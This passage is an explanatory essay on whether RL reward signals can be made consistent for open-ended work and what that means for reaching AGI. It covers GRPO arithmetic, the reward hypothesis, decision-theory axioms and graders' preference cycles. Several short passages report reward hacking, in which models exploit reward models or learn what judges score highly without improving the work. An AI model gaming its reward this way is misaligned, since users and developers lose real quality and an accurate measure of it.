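# Whether reward signals can be made consistent in complex domains, and what this means for reaching artificial general intelligence

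## How reward trains AI models, and the argument that it cannot reach general intelligence

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at a task and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a single number called the reward. Much of the progress of language models in mathematics and programming since late 2024 comes from RL, and in both fields a program can check the result. A great deal of intellectual work cannot be checked this way. For example, no program can determine whether a legal argument will persuade a court, or whether a research direction is worth pursuing for the next two years.

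People who forecast AI disagree about how much this matters. Some conclude that scaling up today's training methods will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the intellectual range of a capable person. Others expect better ways of scoring, skills that carry over from mathematics and code, or more computing power to close the gap.

### How developers make a current model

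Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the base of its R1 model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The resulting model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and dates of office and stopped.

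Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, using the same next-token objective. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and RL trains the main model to give answers that score well. Later models followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts with compared answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the RL itself. RLHF suits qualities such as clarity and tone, which people recognise more easily than they define. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and Lambert warns against optimising too hard for its scores.

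The newest stage replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 writes out its working and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program then gives a reward of 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Tasks whose results a program can check are called verifiable. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, and the quality of an answer is a matter of judgement or becomes clear only from later events.

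In an early result for RLVR, DeepSeek applied it directly to a pretrained model, with no human-written solutions to imitate, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was describing RLVR as the new major stage of training, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek spent about 5% as much computing time on R1's RL as on pretraining, but RL now takes an increasing share of the computing behind leading models. In several 2026 recipes, developers train multiple specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then merge their skills into one model.

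### One training step in numbers

RL researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A training step shifts those probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common procedure for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one problem and two of them are right. The grader, which is whatever scores the attempts (here a program), gives 1 to the right answers and 0 to the others. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that answer did than its group:

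advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two right answers slightly more probable and those of the six wrong answers slightly less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer is reinforced along with the useful steps. The useful steps separate from the rest only over many answers. In its standard form, GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

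The same formula gives the following for other groups of eight:

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all eight answers score the same, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with problems that are far too easy or far too hard. Many developers therefore filter their problems before training, keeping those that the starting model solves, say, 20% to 80% of the time. Because a model that always fails learns nothing, RLVR has to start with a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally.

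Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Doing so gives extra weight to groups of answers that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and some versions of the method leave it out. Without the division, a lone right answer among eight gets +0.875 instead of +2.65. Lambert worries about this change because a lone success on a hard problem may be the most useful example for the model to learn from.

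The division also matters for work without an answer key. If a grader gives one of eight equally good essays 0.51 and the other seven 0.50, the higher-scored essay gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct proof in its group. The model is therefore trained on any difference in the grader's scores, whether or not it reflects a difference in quality.

### Why mathematics and code came first

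DeepSeek's first RL run required grading about 5.3 million answers. It sampled 16 answers to each of 32 problems at every step, for 10,400 steps. A program can grade them using only computing time, but a person who spent one minute on each would need about 44 years of full-time work.

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner attributes this order of events mainly to developers' ability to grade mathematics and code at scale, though she grants that step-by-step thinking helps in both and that code sells. With human graders, the model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay people to read, and fewer people are qualified to grade harder tasks. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) explains in its practical account of RL that a developer who can check the result of an attempt doesn't need to show the model how to reach it, so automatic grading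 also spares developers from writing model solutions.

RL needs answers that can be checked easily and reliably, which Toner points out is different from having a definite answer. Whether a given reaction will produce a given chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A program can instantly check whether a poem meets a list of formal constraints, even though many different poems could meet them. The range of tasks that suit RL therefore doesn't follow the usual division between the sciences and the humanities.

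For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used only fixed rules rather than reward models, because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs. It had no such rules for general requests, including writing, so it used reward models there. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of RL because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without improving the work.

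### What counts as general intelligence

In the argument about reward, AGI means a system that can learn and do most of the intellectual work people do, including open-ended work. Other definitions are also widely used. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with adapted psychological tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists other definitions, including systems that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.

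Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats as a problem. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition or a test.

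### The argument in five premises

In the following case against reaching AGI by today's methods, the "present recipe" means pretraining followed by RLHF and RLVR, scaled up but not changed in kind.

1. General intelligence includes open-ended tasks.
2. RL improves a skill only where the reward for it is consistent.
3. Nobody can supply consistent reward for open-ended tasks at the scale training needs.
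4. Skills that a model learns on verifiable tasks do not transfer far enough to open-ended ones.
5. More computing power under the present recipe does not make up for this.

Therefore, scaling the present recipe will not produce AGI.

Here, a reward is "consistent" if it is coherent, reliable, valid, robust to optimisation and available in sufficient quantity. If the word meant only "good enough for RL to work", premise 2 would be true by definition rather than a claim about the world.

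Premises 2 and 3 together rule out reaching AGI by training directly on open-ended work. Premise 4 rules out the indirect route, in which a model trains on mathematics and code and becomes good at management too. In Toner's similar version of the problem, rapid progress needs either more fields that developers can grade automatically or enough spillover from the fields they can already grade. Premise 5 is the easiest to underrate, because RL is not the only source of skill. Pretraining gives a model considerable competence at essays and advice by imitation, and Toner observes that imitation tends towards the human level, which is all that AGI as defined above requires. Premise 5 therefore has to cover larger pretraining runs as well as longer RL, and anyone who thinks imitation alone could produce a competent manager will reject the argument at this premise.

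The middle premises have support from people who train models. The DeepSeek team wrote that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up pure RL on such tasks "remains an open challenge". *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the tasks themselves. Success is often ambiguous and many-sided, and a response can meet one part of a request while failing another, so a single pass-or-fail mark omits most of what a grader would need to record. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) formally describes the true objective in creative writing or summarising as a hidden quality function for which no verifier exists. In technical work, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents that do research, finds that these agents are often limited more by how well their work can be checked than by what they can do.

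DeepSeek's published scores can support both sides of the argument. The first stage of RL, mostly on reasoning problems, raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers to everyday requests, from 50.1 to 55.8. On a similar benchmark, ArenaHard, the score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. This looks like weak transfer from reasoning problems to everyday requests. The final stage, which added reward models for general requests, raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, so an imperfect reward clearly had an effect. It is harder to tell how much the answers themselves improved, because DeepSeek built the preference data for its helpfulness reward model using a judging prompt in the style of ArenaHard's. A model trained that way may partly have learned to produce what such judges score highly.

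Premises 2 to 5 are empirical. Experiments and the record of released models provide evidence about each, and an answer that held in 2024 may not hold now. Premise 3 is also partly theoretical, because some goals may have no coherent reward, no matter how much money is spent on graders. Premise 1 is mostly a matter of definition.

People draw two different conclusions from this argument. The strong one is that the current way of training models will never produce AGI, at any scale. It requires the premises to hold permanently, so a single affordable method of grading open-ended work would refute it. The weak one is that AGI will arrive later than many people expect, because good reward for open-ended work is scarce and expensive, which slows progress. It requires only that good reward cost more there than elsewhere. Much of the evidence offered for the strong conclusion supports only the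 weak one. For instance, the DeepSeek team wrote that the lack of a robust feedback mechanism "may hinder progress" and hoped that a robust reward model would come.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) leans toward the same view. It rates 17,951 tasks from a US government database of occupations by how well AI could learn them through RL, and it assumes that sparse or delayed feedback slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Because the ratings are built on that assumption, they can't be used as evidence for it.

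### Could a system be general without open-ended skill?

Premise 1 fails if a system could count as generally intelligent while being poor at work that nobody can grade. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest to allowing this. They divide general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, following a standard theory of human cognition. These range from general knowledge, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning to memory, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They describe the material as "well-scoped tasks", and they distinguish human-level AI, which they measure, from "economy-level AI", which they do not. None of the ten abilities requires a system to run a firm or choose a research programme, so a model could in principle score 100% without being able to do either.

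Even this definition only partly avoids the argument, because it includes some open-ended skill in short tasks. The tests include writing with clarity of thought and good organisation, planning, producing many ideas on a theme, and holding a natural conversation, and someone has to judge the results. The definition leaves out long tasks, in which a person makes a chain of decisions over months and nobody knows at the time which of them were good.

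Researchers also disagree about how to combine the ability scores. In a plain average, high scores can offset a low one. GPT-5 reached its 57% with a score of zero for long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that human intelligence depends on adequate ability in every area, and it recomputes the totals using rules that give more weight to low scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. A stricter rule gives premise 1 only limited support, because it can lower the total only for weaknesses in abilities on the list.

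Definitions based on how much work a system can do have a different loophole, the word "most". The forecasting review notes that OpenAI's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the "Competent" level in a widely cited Google DeepMind scheme similarly requires the performance of a median skilled adult "across most tasks". If one counts tasks individually, a system might pass while failing every open-ended task, as long as those tasks are a minority.

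That stops being plausible if we count whole jobs. The occupational database used in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* lists about twenty tasks for each occupation. A system that could do eighteen of a lawyer's twenty tasks, but could not judge which argument to lead with or when to settle, would be a very useful assistant, but few people would say it could do the lawyer's job. Open-ended skill is therefore almost unavoidable under the definition based on professions. The highest of the five levels of generality in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explicitly requires it, since a system at that level can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

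*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) challenges the premise in another way, by arguing that people are good at a limited set of things, so human intelligence is not general and a definition based on it should not use that word. This objection to the word is fair, but it does little to weaken the argument, which concerns the range of work that people do, whatever the ability to do it is called. Building a separate specialist for each field would not help either, because a specialist in corporate strategy would still need something to score its attempts.

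Test results can mislead here because benchmarks, like RL, need a way to grade answers, so tests of general intelligence tend to consist of tasks that somebody can grade. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out their goals for itself, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. These scores are strong evidence of quick learning when the environment responds to every move, but much weaker evidence about work where the response comes a year later or never comes in a form anyone can read.

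Premise 1 therefore holds if AGI means a system that can do most of people's intellectual work, but it can fail if AGI is defined by short tests of ability. Anyone who prefers the narrower definition can reject the argument as a claim about AGI, but they can't then infer from the arrival of AGI that machines can do what managers, advocates and research directors do. Most educated adults would run a company badly and choose mediocre research topics, so the bar in the premise should be the ordinary competence of people who do such work for a living, and no higher.

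## What a consistent reward is, and whether every goal has one

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on whether a reward is consistent. "Consistent" covers five properties, and a reward can have some of them without the others. Three familiar scores illustrate this: the result of a chess game, the mark on a student's essay, and a firm's profit for the year.

| Property | Chess result | Essay mark | Yearly profit |
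|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: a single number to maximise can express the goal | Yes: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Only once someone decides how much clarity counts against originality | Yes, if profit is all the owners want |
| Reliability: the same work gets the same score | Yes: the rules settle a finished game | Partly: two markers can differ, and so can one marker on two days | No: the same decisions earn more in a boom than in a slump |
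| Validity: the score tracks the quality people mean | Yes, if the aim is to win | Partly: polish can pass for thought | Partly: skipping maintenance raises this year's profit and lowers later ones |
| Robustness: the score still tracks that quality after training against it | Yes, unless the program that enforces the rules has a bug | Doubtful: writers learn what markers like | Doubtful: managers can push costs into next year |
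| Availability: developers can get enough scored attempts | Yes: a program can play itself millions of times | As many as the markers have time to read | One a year |

Grading essays by word count would be perfectly reliable but barely valid. Word count might track quality fairly well among students who don't know it affects their grade, then stop tracking it once they find out, which would be a failure of robustness. Two accountants may agree exactly on a firm's profit, but profit is an unreliable score for the firm's manager because luck also affects it.

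Coherence concerns the goal itself, before anyone builds a grader. Whether goals exist that no single number can express is largely a mathematical question.

### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

Much of reinforcement learning (RL) assumes that every goal can be expressed as a reward. The reward hypothesis, which the RL researcher Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if he and Sutton are both right, solving RL is sufficient for building AI.

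In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a bolder claim, about abilities rather than goals. They hypothesise that an agent maximising a simple reward in a rich enough environment will acquire the abilities we associate with intelligence, because it needs them to get the reward. Their example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, predict future mess from conversation, and encourage young children to make less mess. They think the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, persuading people to help, and founding a corporation. As evidence, they cite the game-playing program AlphaZero. Its only reward in Go was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, and from this it learned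 openings, tactics, and when to play safe.

If they are right, nobody needs to grade management, because a system could learn to manage as a means to something easy to count. That would undercut premise 3. But they don't guarantee how many attempts the learning would take, and the analogy with Go is weakest here. AlphaZero could start a new game at any time, while an agent that founds a corporation to collect pebbles must wait years to learn whether doing so helped. Their proposal also differs from the current method because the agent learns continually from its own experience, and they doubt that a fixed collection of data could substitute for this.

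Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to impose external constraints and check them again whenever the household gains a young child or a pet. Glukhov adds that real rewards have several dimensions that often conflict, so someone also has to settle the trade-offs.

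The murderous robot example challenges the reward's validity but not its coherence. It only partly challenges the claim about abilities, because killing a house's occupants takes perception and planning, though perhaps little social skill. The point about trade-offs is a stronger objection, since it implies that a good deal of human judgement has to go into the reward. Silver and colleagues allow for this by supposing that a person occasionally inspects the kitchen, and they suggest that human feedback can convey even goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. But relying on human judgement brings back the problem of grading, which the simple reward was supposed to avoid.

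Other critics questioned how the hypothesis is stated and argued. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its proponents repeat the claim instead of offering specific evidence. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, notes that proponents generalize from a handful of abilities, such as perception and language, to all abilities. As a harder test, he asks whether any environment could reward an agent for designing good RL agents, and he leaves the question open.

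### When one number can express a preference

Decision theory had an exact answer to the question of coherence long before RL existed. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between uncertain prospects. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference between an apple and a banana is fine, but having no view is not.
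- Transitivity: someone who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate.
- Independence: someone who prefers the apple to the banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

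Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a number for each outcome, whose expected value ranks every prospect as the person does. Continuity also gives a way to find the numbers. Suppose the apple gets 1 and the chocolate gets 0. If the person is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 60% chance of the apple and a 40% chance of the chocolate, the banana gets 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a temperature scale.

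Some reasonable-looking goals break these rules. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice. Someone who thinks that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good, violates completeness. They also cite the economist Maurice Allais's paradox, in which common preferences violate independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Under independence, removing it shouldn't change which option people prefer, so no utility function fits both preferences.

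### Decisions over time

The four axioms concern whole outcomes, while RL theory usually deals with rewards that arrive step by step. Bowling and colleagues connect the two. Call everything that has happened so far the history, h, and its utility u(h). The reward for a new step t can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility:

reward for t after h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards sum to the utility of the entire history, counted from zero at the start, so the four axioms are enough for a step-by-step reward to exist. But each reward may depend on everything that came before. Most RL theory assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

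The new axiom says that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, whatever the two histories are. In terms of utility:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Suppose two histories are worth 10 and 4, and the same step is added to the start of each, with a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.9. The longer histories are then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4, but the order stays the same. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists for a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. They have since written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

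Many judgements about open-ended work violate the fifth axiom because they depend on what came before. A worked example improves an essay if the previous paragraph made an abstract claim, but is padding if that paragraph already gave an example. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't reflect this difference.

### A simple goal that additive reward cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that this limit can apply even to very small tasks. Suppose a firm has two offices that must each choose supplier a or supplier b, and the firm wants them to choose differently in case one supplier fails. Then (a, b) and (b, a) are good, and (a, a) and (b, b) are bad. Let r₁ be the reward for the first office's choice and r₂ the reward for the second's, where neither reward depends on what the other office chooses.

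| Choices | Total if each choice has its own reward | Total if the second reward depends on the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | r₁(a) + r₂(b) | 1 |
| b, a | r₁(b) + r₂(a) | 1 |
| a, a | r₁(a) + r₂(a) | 0 |
| b, b | r₁(b) + r₂(b) | 0 |

In the middle column, the totals for the two good pairs add up to r₁(a) + r₁(b) + r₂(a) + r₂(b), and so do the totals for the two bad pairs. Each good pair therefore can't score higher than each bad pair, because the good pairs would then have the larger sum. Discounting the second reward makes no difference, since it only rescales r₂.

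Adding a little memory to the state solves this problem. In RL, the "state" is the information that the reward and the policy can depend on at a given moment. If the state at the second office includes the first office's choice, the reward can be 1 for a different supplier and 0 for the same one, which gives the totals in the right-hand column. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the counterexample by enlarging the state in this way.

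The more of the past a goal depends on, the more states are needed to record it. Another of the 2021 examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. If the state is only the robot's position, no reward singles out this behaviour. Including the direction it first chose fixes this, but makes the number of states about four times as large. If a goal depended on all of thirty earlier yes-or-no decisions, the state would have to distinguish more than a billion histories.

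These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel, Dabney and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and a program checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies the best. They drew 200 tasks for each setting, and in nearly every setting some had no such reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the proof by Abel and colleagues gives a counterexample for each type of task but does not fully describe which tasks fail.

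For language models, the limit is mostly easy to avoid. In the training step described earlier, the grader gives one reward to a complete answer, so the reward can depend on every word of it. A grader that reads a whole essay can reward an example in one place and penalise it in another. The limit returns when a grader scores parts separately and adds up the results, as with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that are each met or not. Suppose a legal brief should rely on exactly one of two incompatible defences. Separate points for each defence can't express that, for the same reason as with the suppliers, but adding the criterion "uses exactly one of the two" can.

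### Several aims at once

Most open-ended work has more than one aim. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an automated taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A weighted sum turns the three into one number, and Silver and colleagues consider this sufficient. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), objecting that Silver and colleagues dismiss RL methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases.

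Limits are harder to express than trade-offs. Suppose a firm wants as much profit as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above, and it has these plans:

| Plan | Profit | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 1 | +0.5 |
| Coin flip between B and C | 2 | 0 |

The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. It also prefers a coin flip between B and C to one between A and C, because both meet the limit on average and the first earns more. Mixing C into both options reverses the preference, which violates independence, so no single utility function can express what the firm wants. Bowling and colleagues conclude that objectives like this don't always count as goals under their definition. That is consistent, but a firm whose regulator sets such a limit still needs two numbers, one to maximise and one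 to keep above a threshold. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite a proof that Markov rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than those with one.

A dislike of risk causes a similar problem, though letting the reward depend on earlier events sometimes solves it. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. If its designer cares enough about a predictable total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it has just received, so that the total is always 1. A reward can teach this only if it takes the first amount into account.

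### When graders' preferences form a cycle

A group of graders can break transitivity even if every member of it is perfectly coherent. Suppose three people rank three answers to the same request:

| Grader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Graders 1 and 3 prefer A to B, graders 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and graders 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each answer loses to another by two votes to one. A reward that agreed with the majority would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A, which is impossible. Bowling and colleagues write that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences".

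A developer might use win rates instead. Answer A gets two thirds of the votes against B and one third against C, for an average of 0.5, and B and C also average 0.5. If the model writes A, B and C once each, the three rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. A reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons would also give the three answers the same score.

When the mix of answers is uneven, the reward signal returns, but it doesn't lead the model to a best answer. Suppose a group contains four answers, A, B, B and C, and each answer's reward is its average share of the votes against the other three, with the two copies of B splitting their votes evenly. A gets 0.56, each B gets 0.50 and C gets 0.44, so training makes A more common. Once A is common, C does best against it, and once C is common, B does. The model can keep cycling through the three answers, even though a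 majority prefers each change.

Developers can avoid this problem by asking for scores instead of rankings. Suppose each grader gives their best answer 10 and their worst 0. For the middle answer, grader 1 gives B an 8, grader 2 gives C a 2, and grader 3 gives A a 3. The totals are 13 for A, 18 for B and 12 for C. These totals form a coherent reward, and B wins even though two of the three graders prefer A to B. But the result now depends on whether an 8 from one grader means the same as an 8 from another, a comparison that rankings don't require.

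The same cycle can arise within one person who compares answers on three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and originality, and chooses whichever answer is better on most of them. Fixed weights or a single overall score would prevent this. A cycle requires disagreement, either between people or between criteria, so it can't occur on a mathematics problem where every grader accepts the same answer key.

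### Rewards that real numbers cannot represent

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues from the nature of numbers that traditional RL will probably not lead to AGI. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough steps of any fixed positive size, however small, will pass any given number. Rewards are real numbers, so they can't faithfully represent a goal whose values lack this property.

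One of Alexander's examples is a robotic surgeon. Suppose there is an endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, yet all significantly better than killing the patient. Suppose also that a significant difference is at least 1 point and the patient's death gets −1,000. If the first procedure gets 0 and each later one gets at least 1 point less, the 1,001st gets −1,000 or lower, which is no better than death. With a larger penalty for death, the same problem occurs later in the series. Alexander grants that the values in medicine may not behave like this, so he also offers a mathematical example. A series of theories starts with the standard axioms of arithmetic, and each later theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. Each theory is significantly stronger than the last, and another theory is significantly stronger than all of them. No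 real-valued reward can reflect all these differences in strength, although an AGI should be able to attempt the task of writing strong theories.

Alexander uses an example with two buttons to argue that a very large reward cannot always stand in for an infinite one. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing on the other presses. The right policy is to keep pressing blue. If a designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, blue remains the better choice for a long time. But after press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing red that many times would give more. The designer could make the blue rewards grow to keep pace, but only by already knowing the right policy and building it into the rewards.

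Alexander considers several remedies:

- In preference-based RL, the agent learns which of two actions or sequences is better, with no numerical reward, which avoids the problem.
- Formal Laurent series are numbers with ranked components, in which any difference in a higher component outweighs every difference in a lower one. They would handle the surgeon and may be practical for simple tasks, but he proves that they still can't represent some richer structures.
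- Hyperreal numbers include infinite and infinitely small quantities. They are rich enough, but their construction relies on a mathematical object that nobody can explicitly exhibit, so he expects them to be useful only for proving theorems.
- Surreal numbers contain all of these systems. He thinks them the most promising, though he hesitates to call them practical.

RLHF does not count as the first remedy, because its reward model outputs a real number.

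The proof is sound, but it needs an infinite series of better and better outcomes. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length can give only finitely many answers, and real numbers can represent any ranking of a finite set, with gaps as large as needed. A mathematician can also attempt Alexander's task without ever having received a reward on an infinite scale, so the ability to attempt it doesn't seem to depend on such rewards.

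A related difficulty remains in finite cases. If avoiding death had absolute priority over relieving pain, no gamble between a cure and death would be exactly as good as living with the pain, which violates continuity. However, people's choices rarely reflect such priorities. Patients accept operations with a small risk of death to relieve pain, so a large finite penalty for death may describe what they want better than an infinite one.

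### Whether incoherent goals stand in the way of AGI

These results restrict how developers can write rewards, but they don't rule out RL producing a generally intelligent system. The limits on Markov reward disappear when the reward can depend on the whole history, as it already does when a grader reads a complete answer. Overcoming the limits on averages requires a second number. Alexander's argument applies to unbounded tasks, and the remedies he proposes would keep most of RL.

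Incomparable values and majority cycles are harder to fix, because adding memory can't give people a ranking they don't have. But people who run companies and argue cases face the same conflicts. Psychologists have long documented departures from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in human behaviour, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A model trained by RL must learn from a single number, which is not how people learn their professions, but it can still learn from a number that is wrong about some comparisons. If graders agree that most briefs are worse than A, B and C, a model can learn to write briefs as good as those three, even though no reward could show which of them is best. Choosing among them requires deciding whose preferences should count, and more skill at writing briefs would not settle that.

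Coherence is also a weak property. The theorems show that a suitable reward exists, but they don't give a practical way to compute it for a complex task. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds a reward from a person's preferences by sorting outcomes and finding the break-even gambles between them. It is efficient when there are few possible observations and actions. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a grader will only ever see a tiny fraction of them. The reward for the rest has to come from something that generalises from people's judgements, and that reward can be coherent and still be wrong about which texts are good. Premise 3 therefore gets little support from the mathematics of goals and depends mainly on whether graders can be reliable, valid, robust and cheap enough.

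## How reward is produced when no answer key exists

RLHF and RLVR differ only in the function that scores an answer, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out formally. To apply RL to open-ended work, a developer therefore has to find a new scoring function. The candidates differ mainly in what developers must have before training starts.

| Source of the reward | What it scores | What developers need beforehand |
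|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A whole answer | Many pairs of answers that people have compared |
| Language model as judge | A whole answer, or two side by side | Grading instructions |
| Rubric | Each criterion, then a total | Weighted criteria for each prompt, or a guideline for writing them |
| Judge trained by RL | Two or more answers side by side | Judging tasks with known verdicts |
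| Probability of a reference answer | The reasoning that leads up to the answer | A reference answer for every prompt |

### Reward models learned from comparisons

The usual way to train a reward model on compared pairs of answers, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

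If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would change no prediction. A poem and a contract that both score 3 therefore may not be equally good.

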